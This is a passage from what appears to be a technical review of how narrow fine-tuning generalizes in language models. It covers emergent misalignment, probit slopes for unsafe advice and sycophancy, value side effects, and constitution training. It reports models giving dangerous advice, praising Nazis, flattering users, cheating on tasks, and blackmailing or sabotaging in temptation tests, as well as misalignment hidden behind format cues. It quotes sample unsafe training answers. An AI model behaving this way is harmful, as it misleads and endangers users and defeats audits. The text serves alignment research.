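Trained behaviour can also spread much further than a developer wants. In February 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer programming requests with insecure code without warning the user. When asked about things unrelated to code, the model then sometimes praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice or expressed a willingness to harm people, which Betley and colleagues called emergent misalignment. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, it gave such answers 20 per cent of the time on eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked afterwards for their interesting results, and 6 per cent of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance.

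Later work shows how much those rates depend on the model and the data. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with over 200 billion parameters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also reports it in GPT-4.1 and in two Qwen models with 235 and 397 billion parameters. Reckless medical advice had a wider effect than insecure code, and made all 12 models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on it more misaligned. This is partly because their test questions are about harm and safety, which are close to the subject of the training data.

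### Five models and two bad habits

In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) looked for a rule relating a behaviour's rate in the trained domain to its rate in other domains. They studied two personas, their term for consistent patterns of behaviour: giving unsafe advice, and sycophancy, which here means agreeing with whatever the user believes.

| Behaviour | Trained on | Also tested on | Example of a training answer |
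|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe advice | Medicine or extreme sports | The other of the two, cooking, cybersecurity, DIY, social advice | A new skateboarder should start on big sets of stairs, without protective gear |
| Sycophancy | Law or medicine | The other of the two, finance, security, sports | The user is right to answer a competitor's legal threat by sending over all the company's confidential information |

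Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned five models with between 7 and 14 billion parameters: Llama 3, OLMo 3, Falcon Mamba (which isn't a transformer) and two sizes of Qwen2.5. Each training run targeted one behaviour in one domain. The learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights, ranged from a hundred-millionth to a hundredth, so some models hardly changed while others gave unsafe advice almost every time. Another language model classified each answer as showing the behaviour, not showing it or incoherent. They discarded any test in which at least a quarter of the answers were incoherent.

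### From one rate to another

Rates can't go below 0 or above 100 per cent, so a plot of one rate against another usually bends near the ends. The probit transform stretches the ends of the scale. It replaces each rate with the point on a bell curve that has that share of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes about 1, and 16 per cent becomes about −1. The step from 95 to 99 per cent is almost three times as large on this scale as the step from 50 to 60.

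A rate of exactly zero would become minus infinity. Mukherjee and colleagues avoid this by adding half an answer to the count and one to the total, so k unsafe answers out of n give a rate of (k + 0.5) ÷ (n + 1). They then fit a straight line:

Φ⁻¹(rate elsewhere) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate in the trained domain)

Φ⁻¹ is the probit transform. The slope β measures how fast the transformed rate elsewhere rises with the transformed rate in the trained domain. The intercept α sets the rate elsewhere when the rate in the trained domain is 50 per cent, because the last term is then zero.

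For models trained on medical advice and tested on DIY, the published slopes range from 0.56 to 0.70, depending on how the answers are judged. The table uses a slope of 0.6 and an invented intercept of −0.8. For example, a rate of 80 per cent in medicine transforms to 0.84. The line then gives 0.6 × 0.84 − 0.8 = −0.30, which converts back to 38 per cent for DIY.

| Unsafe answers in medicine | Transformed | Predicted for DIY, transformed | Predicted unsafe answers in DIY | DIY ÷ medicine |
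|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.84 | −1.30 | 10% | 0.48 |
| 50% | 0.00 | −0.80 | 21% | 0.42 |
| 80% | 0.84 | −0.30 | 38% | 0.48 |
| 95% | 1.64 | 0.19 | 57% | 0.60 |

All four models lie on the same line, but the ratio in the last column ranges from 0.42 to 0.60. Ratios of raw rates therefore can't be compared between models that learned the behaviour to different degrees.

### How well the line predicts

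When Mukherjee and colleagues pooled all five models, the line fitted well for each of the 14 pairs of domains in their main results. R², the share of the variation in the other domain's transformed rates that the line explains, was at least 0.9 for every pair. The wide range of learning rates made a high R² easier to reach, because some runs learned almost nothing and others learned almost everything, which spread the points across the plot.

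Predicting a model left out of the fit is a harder test. Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the line to four models and used it to predict the fifth. They then repeated the test leaving out whole model families, so both sizes of Qwen were left out together. These tests also include four pairs with sycophancy training on medicine, bringing the total to 18 pairs.

| Behaviour | Left out of the fit | Tests | Median R² | Tests with negative R² | Median error, in percentage points |
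|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe advice | One model | 50 | 0.67 | 7 | 10.1 |
| Sycophancy | One model | 40 | 0.94 | 0 | 9.9 |
| Unsafe advice | One family | 40 | 0.65 | 6 | 11.2 |
| Sycophancy | One family | 32 | 0.92 | 0 | 10.6 |

A negative R² means that the line did worse than guessing the left-out model's own average every time. R² is much lower for unsafe advice, but the errors in percentage points are almost the same for both behaviours. R² compares the error with how much the rates vary, so an ordinary error produces a very low R² when a model's rates in other domains vary little. An error of about 10 points is small enough to distinguish a rate of 30 per cent from one of 80, but not 2 per cent from 8, which may be the difference a developer cares about.

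OLMo is the clearest exception. When models trained on extreme sports answered medical questions, OLMo's slope was 0.16, while the other four had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66. When they answered cooking questions, predicting OLMo from the others gave an R² of −6.81, so a line fitted to several models can be badly wrong for another model.

The choice of judging instructions changes the rates far more than the slopes. Mukherjee and colleagues judged 547,156 answers about medicine and DIY both with their own instructions and with those of Betley and colleagues, which cover only severe misalignment. They judged 25.4 per cent of the answers unsafe with their own instructions and 4.3 per cent with the older ones. The relation was close to linear under both, with fairly similar slopes.

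The line is an observed regularity, and research on image classifiers shows that it can fail. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found the same kind of line between accuracy on familiar images and accuracy on unfamiliar ones, across many datasets and thousands of models. But models that were 95 per cent accurate on breast-tissue images from familiar hospitals scored from 50 to 95 per cent on images from a new one. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that when the data contain misleading shortcuts, the relation stays curved even after the probit transform. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that noisy labels combined with irrelevant features can reverse the relation, so that models that are more accurate on familiar data do worse on unfamiliar data.

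### Settings that only change how much a model learns

A developer who wants less spread might try a lower learning rate or stronger regularization, which limits how freely training can change the weights. Weight decay does this by pulling the weights towards zero. Low-rank training (LoRA) keeps the original weight matrices fixed and learns a small correction to each, built from a limited number of patterns.

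In Mukherjee and colleagues' experiments, these settings mostly moved a model along its line. For the larger Qwen model trained on medical advice, the slopes differed by at most 0.13 in any domain, both between low-rank and full training and across values of weight decay. The settings reduced unsafe DIY advice mainly by reducing unsafe medical advice. In the invented example, weakening the training until the medical rate falls from 80 to 20 per cent also lowers the DIY rate from 38 to 10 per cent, but the model hasn't learned a narrower behaviour.

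A likely reason is that the training settings change how far the model shifts, while the examples determine the direction. If unsafe medical and unsafe DIY answers depend on many of the same internal features, weaker training strengthens those features less, so the rates of both fall. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this. They compared a model's internal signals before and after narrow fine-tuning and found that the signals for training questions and unrelated test questions had shifted in similar directions.

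They also searched directly for runs that departed from the line. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice using several learning-rate schedules, including cyclical ones, and looked for pairs of runs in which one had learned the training data at least as well as the other but behaved better elsewhere. The largest such advantage shrank steadily as they added test questions, which suggests that most of it was noise.

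Schreiber and Goldstein's results seem to contradict this. Training GPT-4o on insecure code at 3 per cent of the usual learning rate removed 76.5 per cent of the misalignment while preserving 97.7 per cent of the performance on the coding task. But small differences near 100 per cent are large on a probit line. The step from 97.7 to 99.9 per cent is slightly larger than the step from 50 to 84, so two models that both seem to have mastered a task may be far apart on the line. This may not explain the whole result, since the coding score isn't the same kind of measure as a rate of unsafe advice. With medical advice, which is closer to what Mukherjee and colleagues studied, the results don't conflict. Misalignment appeared after 38.6 per cent of the progress on average, and no model could keep 90 per cent of what it had learned without becoming misaligned.

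*BLOCK-EM* (2026) identifies a small set of internal features that control the misaligned behaviour and penalizes the model for strengthening them during fine-tuning. This removed up to 95 per cent of emergent misalignment without hurting the trained task, so the penalty did more than weaken learning. The misalignment returned when training continued long enough, perhaps through other features.

### Training only the later layers

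Mukherjee and colleagues found a simpler way to change the slope by training only three neighbouring layers and freezing the rest. For unsafe advice, the slope generally fell as the trained layers moved closer to the output. Training the last three layers gave a lower slope than training the first three in all 10 pooled pairs and in 48 of 50 comparisons within a single model. From medicine to DIY, the slope was 0.63 for the first three layers and 0.37 for the last three.

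Training early layers can also spread a behaviour more than training the whole model. When OLMo was trained on unsafe medical advice, its slope for extreme sports was 1.15 when only the first three layers were trained, 0.82 when all layers were trained and 0.69 when only the last three were.

A lower slope doesn't guarantee a lower rate in other domains, because the intercept may differ too. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore also made a matched comparison, like the one for programming problems in the previous section. They paired runs that trained the first or last three layers and had rates within two percentage points of each other in the trained domain. This gave 1,450 comparisons across the other domains.

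| Rate in the trained domain | Comparisons | Last layers spread less | Median difference elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 1,450 | 63.2% | −1.95 points |
| At least 50% in both runs | 376 | 94.4% | −28.23 points |

Training the last layers therefore makes a large difference only once the model has learned the behaviour well. About three quarters of the paired runs come from one Qwen model, and both sides of the comparison involved training only three layers, so the table doesn't show how much a developer would gain by training the last layers instead of the whole model.

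Nobody has established why depth matters. One guess is that early layers produce signals that all later layers use, so a change there affects more kinds of questions. But when Mukherjee and colleagues added a signal for unsafe advice to one layer at a time, without changing the weights, the middle layers produced the most unsafe answers, and the slope showed no consistent trend with depth. The pattern did recur in an ordinary reading test, where the model answered questions about Wikipedia passages and then about other kinds of text and other languages.

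Sycophancy, by contrast, was about as common in other domains as in the trained domain, whether Mukherjee and colleagues trained the first or the last layers. This corresponds to a slope near 1 and an intercept near 0. They suggest that sycophancy generalizes more easily.

The questions may also be partly responsible. In both published sycophancy examples, the user gives a name and then states a mistaken belief beginning with "I believe that". If the test questions follow the same template, a model could learn to agree whenever it sees that wording, and changing the subject from law to finance would hardly matter. The published unsafe-advice examples share no such template, and the questions in those tests come from more than one source. A fairer comparison would word the mistaken beliefs in many different ways and refit the slopes.

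### What a low rate elsewhere can mean

A low rate in other advice domains may only reflect weak training, as with the 10 per cent DIY rate in the invented example. The slope describes reach better than the raw rate because it shows how the behaviour spreads as the model learns more of it.

Measuring a slope takes several versions of the model that have learned the behaviour to different degrees, because one finished model gives only a single data point. Versions saved during training may be enough, since Miller and colleagues found that image classifiers stay on the same line throughout training. An auditor with only the finished model could compare it with a line fitted to other models, but would have to accept errors of around 10 points.

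The intercept should be reported along with the slope. Two lines with a slope of 0.6 and intercepts of −0.8 and −1.6 predict DIY rates of 21 and 5 per cent when the medical rate is 50 per cent. Reporting the predicted rate elsewhere at one or two fixed rates in the trained domain would combine both numbers and be easier to understand. The judging instructions should stay the same, because the slope for training only the last layers ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 under different instructions, and the top of that range is almost as high as the lowest slope for training the whole model.

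Even a well-measured low rate can be misleading if the behaviour depends on a cue that the test leaves out. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. With up to 90 per cent insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time. When the system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate was 25.0 per cent with 90 per cent insecure code and still 22.3 per cent with only 20 per cent.

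In a second experiment, a fifth of the training data consisted of fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model never gave a misaligned answer to someone bored on a road trip, but did so 8.7 per cent of the time for someone bored on a fishing trip. A line fitted only to the ordinary questions would be flat at zero, so an auditor relying on it would miss the spread. Auditors should therefore ask each distant question twice, once plainly and once with some feature of the training data, such as its format or setting.

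### The slope as a distance between domains

Medicine, cooking and cybersecurity have no natural order, so plotting a reach curve over them requires defining a distance between them. The slope could provide one, with 1 for domains that behave as a single domain and lower values for domains further apart. Deriving a distance from transfer has precedents. *Taskonomy* (2018) measured how well a network trained on one visual task could be adapted to another and turned the results into a table of affinities between tasks. Achille, Paolini and colleagues (2019), in *The Information Complexity of Learning Tasks, their Structure and their Distance*, define a distance that differs by direction, because learning a second task after a first may be easier than the reverse.

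A distance based on slopes would also need to differ by direction. OLMo's slope was 0.82 from medicine to extreme sports but only 0.16 from extreme sports to medicine. This asymmetry is acceptable because an audit always starts from the trained domain. The distance would also depend on the model and on which layers the developer trained, which is harder to accept. For example, the slope from medicine to DIY was 0.63 in one case and 0.37 in another.

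The distance would also depend on the behaviour. Medicine and sports appear in both sets of experiments, and they are practically one domain for sycophancy but clearly separate for unsafe advice.

A simple model shows what the slope mixes together. Suppose training gives a model a tendency t towards unsafe advice, and each question has a threshold that the tendency must exceed before the answer is unsafe. If the thresholds in the trained domain follow a bell curve with mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, the transformed rate there is (t − μ₁) ÷ σ₁. If only a share c of the tendency carries over to the other domain, the transformed rate there is (ct − μ₂) ÷ σ₂. Combining the two gives a straight line with this slope:

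β = c × σ₁ ÷ σ₂

A slope of 0.6 could mean that 60 per cent of the tendency carries over to a domain whose questions vary just as much in how easily they draw an unsafe answer. It could also mean that all of the tendency carries over to a domain whose questions vary more in this respect. Only the first case shows distance in the intended sense, and the slope alone isn't enough to tell which case applies.

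The audit can also be circular. If an auditor orders the domains by how much a behaviour spread to each one and then plots the spread against that order, the curve will always fall. The order has to come from other models or earlier interventions and then be tested on the new model. Slopes could then provide a rough ranking of domains for one behaviour and one way of training, but not a general map of how far apart the domains are.

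Such a ranking would also cover only changes of topic. Sycophancy spreads from one topic to another almost undiminished, but *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that training models to be sycophantic raised their scores on tests of other kinds of misalignment, such as deception, by less than five percentage points.

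## Values: how training on one changes the others

When sycophancy spreads from law to finance, the same behaviour appears in a new topic. Training on one value can also change how a model acts on quite different values. For example, training a model to be kinder can make it less truthful. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured this by training models on one value at a time and testing each model on 66 values.

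### Sixty-six values from a constitution

The values come from Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how its Claude models should behave. Earlier researchers had divided it into 211 rules. Liu and colleagues kept a rule only if a model could follow or break it in a single reply and would write examples that break it, then merged near-duplicates. The remaining 66 include giving honest feedback on creative work, avoiding unnecessary padding and offering practical advice that makes risky activities safer. Models wouldn't write examples that break rules such as refusing to help with biological weapons, so the results don't cover some of the rules that matter most.

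For preference training, Liu and colleagues took pairs of answers from six public datasets and had a language model judge which answer better followed each value. This gave them 4,000 pairs for each of 49 values, but too few for the other 17. For supervised fine-tuning, a language model wrote 5,000 example conversations for each of the 66 values. They applied both methods to four base models, two Olmo and two Qwen, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. This produced 460 trained models, though the main comparison uses only the 49 values that both methods cover.

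Each test scenario sets two values against each other. In one, a gardener has no time to look anything up and wants a plain yes or no about pruning roses before a frost. The model can give a confident answer or explain that it depends on local conditions. Liu and colleagues skipped 116 pairs of values with very similar descriptions and generated scenarios for the other 2,029. After quality checks, 11,188 scenarios remained. A language model scores how far each reply supports a value. The tested model's adherence to a value, from 0 to 1, is the average over all the scenarios involving that value.

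### The effect of one value on another

Let a be a model's adherence to value v₂ before training and a′ its adherence after training on value v₁. The effect of v₁ on v₂ is:

G(v₁, v₂) = (a′ − a) ÷ (1 − a) if a′ ≥ a

G(v₁, v₂) = (a′ − a) ÷ a if a′ < a

A gain is therefore a share of the headroom, as with the programming problems, while a loss is a share of the adherence the model had before. Suppose a developer trains a model to give clear answers without needless hedging. These invented figures show what might happen to other values:

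| Value tested | Before | After | Calculation | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding padding | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.18 ÷ 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Acknowledging uncertainty | 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.10 ÷ 0.40 | −0.25 |
| Fixing only the requested code | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 ÷ 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Stating political facts accurately | 0.90 | 0.85 | −0.05 ÷ 0.90 | −0.06 |

The last two rows have changes of the same size, but the gain counts nine times as much as the loss. This matters for reading individual results but hardly affects their order. On one Qwen model, the effects had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the plain differences in adherence. (A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put everything in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated.)

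### Spread, losses and stability

Calculating G for every pair of trained and tested values gives a matrix with 49 rows for the trained values and 66 columns for the tested ones. For preference training on the eight-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average effect on the trained value was 0.33, and the average absolute effect on other values was 0.18. Training on one value therefore moved the others, on average, more than half as far as the trained value, though some of those effects were negative.

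The worst effect in that matrix was −0.79. The largest absolute drop in adherence was 0.70, and if both figures belong to the same pair of values, adherence fell from about 0.89 to 0.19. Liu and colleagues don't name the values involved. One plausible clash is between giving clear answers and acknowledging uncertainty, since a model that learns to avoid hedging can also stop giving warranted warnings.

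The pattern of effects was much the same from one model to another but differed more between training methods. These are averages of the published correlations between the eight matrices:

| Matrices compared | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Two models, both with preference training | 0.91 |
| Two models, both with supervised fine-tuning | 0.90 |
| Preference training and supervised fine-tuning | 0.65 |
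| All pairs | 0.76 |

So a matrix measured on one model is a good forecast for another model trained on the same data. But this agreement may not come from links between particular values. The matrices would also agree if almost any training raised adherence to some values and lowered adherence to others, even if it made little difference which value was trained.

### Predicting the effects before training

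Measuring a whole matrix takes many training runs, so Liu and colleagues tested whether they could predict it from the similarity between values, which takes less compute to measure. Similarity between written descriptions of the values, which researchers often use to sort values into categories, had a rank correlation of only 0.05 with the measured effects. Comparing example texts that follow and oppose each value worked substantially better, even with the same text-comparison software.

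The most successful measures use the model's internal signals. To compute a persona vector, Liu and colleagues prompt the model to follow a value in some answers and oppose it in others. They average the signals in one layer over each set and subtract:

p(v) = average signal when following v − average signal when opposing v

They then compare the vectors of two values by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. To choose the layer in the smaller models, they add each candidate vector to the model's signals and keep the layer where this changes behaviour most. Other layers give almost the same similarities, except for the last layer in the Qwen models.

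The gradient measure uses the same pairs of answers. For each pair, Liu and colleagues calculate which change in the layer's signals would most quickly reduce the preference-training loss, the number that training is designed to minimize. They then average these directions to get one vector per value. The method comes from *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* (Sun, Conmy and Engels, 2026), which reports a generally positive correlation between predicted and actual changes in values but warns of possible confounders.

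The best activation-based measures reached a correlation of 0.45, which means they account for about 20 per cent (0.45²) of the variation in the ranks. Suppose we take two pairs of values at random and guess that training will spread more within the pair whose values look more similar. If similarity and spread both follow a bell curve, the guess will be right about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent using written descriptions and 50 per cent by chance. This is useful for deciding which values to test first, but too weak to justify leaving any out.

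Liu and colleagues compare the 0.45 with a ceiling of 0.89. Similarity is the same in both directions, but the effect of honesty on kindness may differ from the effect of kindness on honesty, so similarity can't match the effects perfectly. They calculate the ceiling by averaging the effects in the two directions and correlating the averages with the original matrix. Because each average includes the effect it is compared with, the correlation would be about 0.71 even if the two directions were unrelated. A ceiling of 0.89 therefore implies a correlation of only about 0.6 between the two directions.

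That ceiling also doesn't measure how noisy the effects are. *may research note*, which describes a pilot of the project with nine values, reports a closer measure. In the pilot, training and testing on different splits of the same data gave matrices with a correlation of about 0.8. Persona vectors reached a correlation of 0.32, and the matrix from another model reached about 0.63.

More detailed knowledge of the training data didn't close the gap. When Liu and colleagues computed persona vectors from the actual preference pairs instead of general examples, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, and the gradient measure got worse.

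Liu and colleagues also found that models returned to their trained values more often after a violation when those values had more similar persona vectors. They trained one model on each of 64 sets of six values, then put an answer that violated the set into the conversation and asked the model to continue. The correlation between persona vector similarity and how often models returned to their values was 0.43. For similarity between descriptions of the values, the correlation was 0.12, which could easily be chance.

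They also used the vectors to sort 266 values from real conversations into four groups. The similarities between values were strongly correlated across two models (0.82), but the groupings matched poorly (0.24 on a scale where 1 is identical and 0 is chance). An auditor can therefore rely more on the similarities than on the boundaries between groups.

### Losses built into the test

Every scenario sets two values against each other, so training on one can directly lower the other's score, but only slightly. Each value appears in about 339 scenarios on average, and only five or six of those set it against any particular other value. Even if training reversed the outcome of all five or six, adherence to the other value would fall by less than two percentage points.

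The indirect effect may be much larger. If the scores of the two values in a scenario always add up to 1, as a choice between opposed actions suggests, then every gain for one value is an equal loss for the other, and the changes cancel out across all the scenarios. A model that learned to serve both values better would show no improvement, and many losses in the matrix would not be evidence that training had made the model worse. The matrix measures changes in priority, which matter, but an audit also needs tests that a model can pass or fail on each value separately.

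Some of the measured spread may also come from overlap in the data. Liu and colleagues assigned each preference pair to one value without requiring it to be irrelevant to the others, so a pair that favours honest feedback may also favour clear answers. Training on such a pair acts on both values directly. An auditor should therefore measure distance from the examples themselves, as with implanted facts.

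The same problem can arise with style. *Deep Value Benchmark* tested nine models with preferences in which a value, such as justice, always appeared with a superficial feature, such as formal language. When later choices separated the two, the models followed the value only 30 per cent of the time, which is less than chance.

Liu and colleagues also used one model, Qwen-3.6-27B, to label the preference pairs, write the fine-tuning examples, create the scenarios and judge the replies. If its interpretation of a value is wrong, the training and the test will contain the same mistake, and the trained models will appear to have learned the value well. The results may also depend on the form of the test. *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities* (2026), which introduced this kind of scenario, found that models give less priority to values such as harmlessness, and more to values such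 as user autonomy, in open-ended conversations than in multiple-choice questions.

### Warmer models make more mistakes

Tests with objectively correct answers avoid the problem of built-in losses. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) used such tests in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* to measure the effects of training for warmth. They took 3,667 pairs of messages from real conversations, had a model rewrite the replies in a warmer style while keeping their content, and fine-tuned five models, from Llama 8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten pairs.

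The warm models made more mistakes than the original models on all four tests. The error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.2 on disinformation and 4.9 on general knowledge. The gap widened to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and to 12.1 points when the user also expressed an emotion.

A control experiment makes it unlikely that fine-tuning in general caused the increase in errors. Two models trained on the same conversations, rewritten in a cold and direct style, did about as well as the original models or better, with changes ranging from 3 points more errors to 13 points fewer. The warm models gave shorter replies, but controlling for length reduced their average increase in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

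Standard checks would have missed most of this damage. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before, and only one of the five scored lower on a broad knowledge test. The damage was clearest where a warm reply would differ from a truthful one, such as when a sad user is wrong about something. Probes chosen only by their distance from the training conversations could easily leave out such cases.

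In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) looked for side effects of training eight models on 15 values. For each value, they selected preference pairs in which only one answer expressed it and trained the models to prefer that answer. They then checked which values the models expressed in replies to 6,360 requests about political issues. Training on creativity also increased expressions of innovation, training on justice increased those of fairness, and training on honesty increased those of respect and transparency. Some of these related values may be different names for nearly the same behaviour.

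Other effects were less expected. Training on any of the 15 values made the models more empathetic and more inclined to validate the user. Training on honesty, empathy or respect for the law made them refuse more harmful requests, while training on creativity reduced refusals even more than training on deception or violence did.

Training may not have caused most of these side effects, however, because the models tested also had a system prompt telling them to express the value. In the instruction-tuned Mistral model, the target value appeared in 2.8 per cent of replies at first, 4.5 per cent after training alone, 42.9 per cent with the prompt alone and 48.8 per cent with both. The prompt accounted for nearly all of the increase in models that had already been through post-training. Training mattered more in base models. In Llama's base model, the rate rose from 1.4 to 8.8 per cent with training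 alone and to 27.4 per cent with both, while the prompt alone had no effect. An audit of a training intervention should therefore repeat such tests without the prompt.

### When a good value brings others with it

Side effects can also be beneficial. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5 per cent of an OpenAI model's reinforcement learning data with conversations in which the model was rewarded for 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. A comparison model received the same amount of training on ordinary data only. The researchers compared the two models on 53 tests that they had not built from the new conversations. The model trained on those conversations did better on 44 of the tests, and its scores were 9.1 percentage points higher on average across all 53. After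 correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

For a second model, that 5 per cent contained only health conversations. The model improved on 17 of 19 tests outside health and got significantly worse on one. On programming tasks that can't be solved honestly, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Its score on a general test of misalignment improved from 0.840 to 0.877, which could be chance. In the reverse experiment, a model trained without any health or science conversations improved on health tests.

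This is strong evidence that training on one topic changes behavior on others, as with unsafe advice, though here the change is desirable. It is weaker evidence that training on one value changes another, because the training rewarded many traits at once and some of the tests measure traits closely related to the rewarded ones. A model rewarded for truthfulness about medicine may deceive less elsewhere because it has become more truthful. To find out how training on truthfulness affects fairness, the researchers would have to train on one trait at a time, as Liu and colleagues did.

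The mostly positive results are compatible with the many losses Liu and colleagues found. Most of the OpenAI tests let a model improve on one value without losing on another, so they can detect general improvement that a test of priorities would miss. But improvement on one such test is only weak evidence of improvement on the others. Across OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5, the average rank correlation between pairs of alignment tests was only 0.107.

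### Training on the reasons

A developer can also train on a whole constitution, including its explanations. Anthropic gives reasons for the rules in its constitution because it thinks this makes training more likely to produce good values. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on situations that tempt a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

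Fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar situations in which the assistant resists temptation lowered the rate of misaligned actions only from 22 to 15 per cent. The rate fell to about 3 per cent when the training replies also discussed the model's ethics and values, and to about 1 per cent with a larger set of these replies, containing 85 million tokens.

Other training conversations were further from the test: a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. Three million tokens of these matched the result from 85 million tokens of temptations, and the model also did better on a broader set of automated audits. The largest reduction in the rate came from having Claude rewrite each reply to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without that step, the rate was 19 per cent.

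Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well, which reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. When they rewrote documents of this kind as conversations with the same information, models learned the facts about the constitution less reliably, but the two formats differed much less on open-ended questions about it.

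These results fit the idea that training on reasons generalizes further than training on examples of good conduct, but the better replies differed in more than their reasons. The instructions and rewriting that added explanations may also have made the replies more careful and consistent. A cleaner test would keep the situation and action the same and change only the justification.

Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, come close to that. They wrote four constitutions, based on consequentialism (which judges actions by their outcomes), deontology (which judges them by duties and rules), virtue ethics, and obedience to humans. For each constitution, a model criticized and rewrote answers to the same harmful requests. The researchers then fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model on the results, using 500 safety examples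 and 500 ordinary ones. They trained some models on many kinds of harmful request, and others on only harassment or only illegal acts.

Before this training, more than 90 per cent of the model's answers to harmful requests were unsafe. On a test covering many kinds of harm, the rate fell by about 56 percentage points even in the worst of the narrowly trained models. The reasoning in the refusals also affected the models' moral opinions. Models trained on consequentialist refusals agreed more with utilitarian statements and less with statements about duty, and deontological refusals had the opposite effect, although the training requests didn't ask for either kind of opinion. The evidence is weaker for the other two constitutions, because the original model already tended to agree with virtue ethics and the obedient models often hedged.

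The best constitution also depended on how far the test was from the training. With varied safety examples, virtue ethics produced the safest model. When the examples covered only harassment, the consequentialist model was the safest across the wider test. The researchers also trained models narrowly on illegal acts, with misinformation filtered out. After that training, the consequentialist model did worse on misinformation than the deontological and virtue-ethics models, though all three had done equally well after broad training.

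## Which measure of distance predicts the spread

The eight main cases measure distance in different ways, and they also differ in what they score and what counts as success.

| Case | Target | Measure of distance | Score | Ideal curve | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RippleEdits | An edited fact | Steps in a graph of facts, up to two | Correct answers on six tests | Flat at the maximum for consequences, zero for other facts | The model can copy the inserted object |
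| MQuAKE | One or more edited facts | Length of the chain | New answer to at least one of three wordings | Flat at the maximum | Many expected answers are wrong |
| Two-step questions | A fact learned on its own | One added fact | Accuracy compared with chains of unedited facts | Flat | The model may be bad at combining any facts |
| Implanted claims | A false claim | Three kinds of question, in rough order | Share of answers that fit the claim | Flat for strict consequences, lower for probable ones | The training documents may state the answer |
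| *RippleBench* | A removed topic | Similarity between articles | Loss of accuracy | A cliff at the edge of the topic | An article far from one removed topic may be close to another |
| Programming | Solutions to 64 problems | Features that two problems share | Gain as a share of the headroom | Flat while the solution stays the same | General improvement looks like transfer |
| Bad advice and sycophancy | A behaviour in one domain | Fitted slope between two domains | Rate of the behaviour | Zero outside the trained domain | Models learn the behaviour to different degrees |
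| Values | One value | Similarity of persona vectors | Change in adherence | Depends on the developer's aim | Test scenarios set values against each other |

The measures fall into five groups. RippleEdits, MQuAKE and the two-step questions measure distance in hops, and the tests of implanted claims are similar but have no exact count. *RippleBench* uses similarity of meaning. For programming problems, Zhang and colleagues remove one shared feature at a time. Mukherjee and colleagues fit a slope between two domains, and Liu and colleagues measure how close two values are inside the model.

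These five measures estimate different things. Hops show which answers should change if the target does. Slopes and internal similarities are used to try to predict which answers will change, whether or not they should. Researchers often use similarity of meaning for both purposes.

### The case for counting inferences

The facts used to measure inference distance also determine the expected answer. Anyone who doubts that Messi's transfer makes the Potomac the expected answer can look up the three added facts and dispute any of them. A similarity score of 0.7 between two questions doesn't show what the second answer should be, or whether it should change at all.

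The count also stays the same across models, so an auditor can compare two models or two training methods on one scale. The auditor would have to recalculate an internal measure for each model.

The number of hops predicts the spread poorly, though. Success rates in RippleEdits varied enormously between tests at the same distance, and a change often fails to carry over to a reversed question, even though that question is zero hops away. Spillover is a bigger problem, because a fact that doesn't depend on the target has no hop count. Messi's birthplace, the population of Poland and the existence of Harry Potter all belong in the row marked "None", so an auditor can't use inference distance to decide which to check first.

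### GradSim

*Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced GradSim, the best-known early attempt to predict where an edit spreads. It is based on the idea that two facts stored in the same weights will respond to the same changes.

The gradient of an answer's probability is a list of numbers, one for each weight, showing how the probability would respond to a small change in that weight. Let P(x) be the probability of the original answer to the edited question and P(y) the probability of the original answer to a related one. GradSim is the cosine of the angle between their gradients:

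GradSim(x, y) = cos(∇P(x), ∇P(y))

A short calculation shows why gradient similarity might predict the spread. Let P(x) be the probability that the model gives its old answer to x. A training step that moves the weights by −η∇P(x), where η is small, lowers P(x) and changes P(y) by about −η∇P(x)·∇P(y). If the two gradients point the same way, both old answers become less likely.

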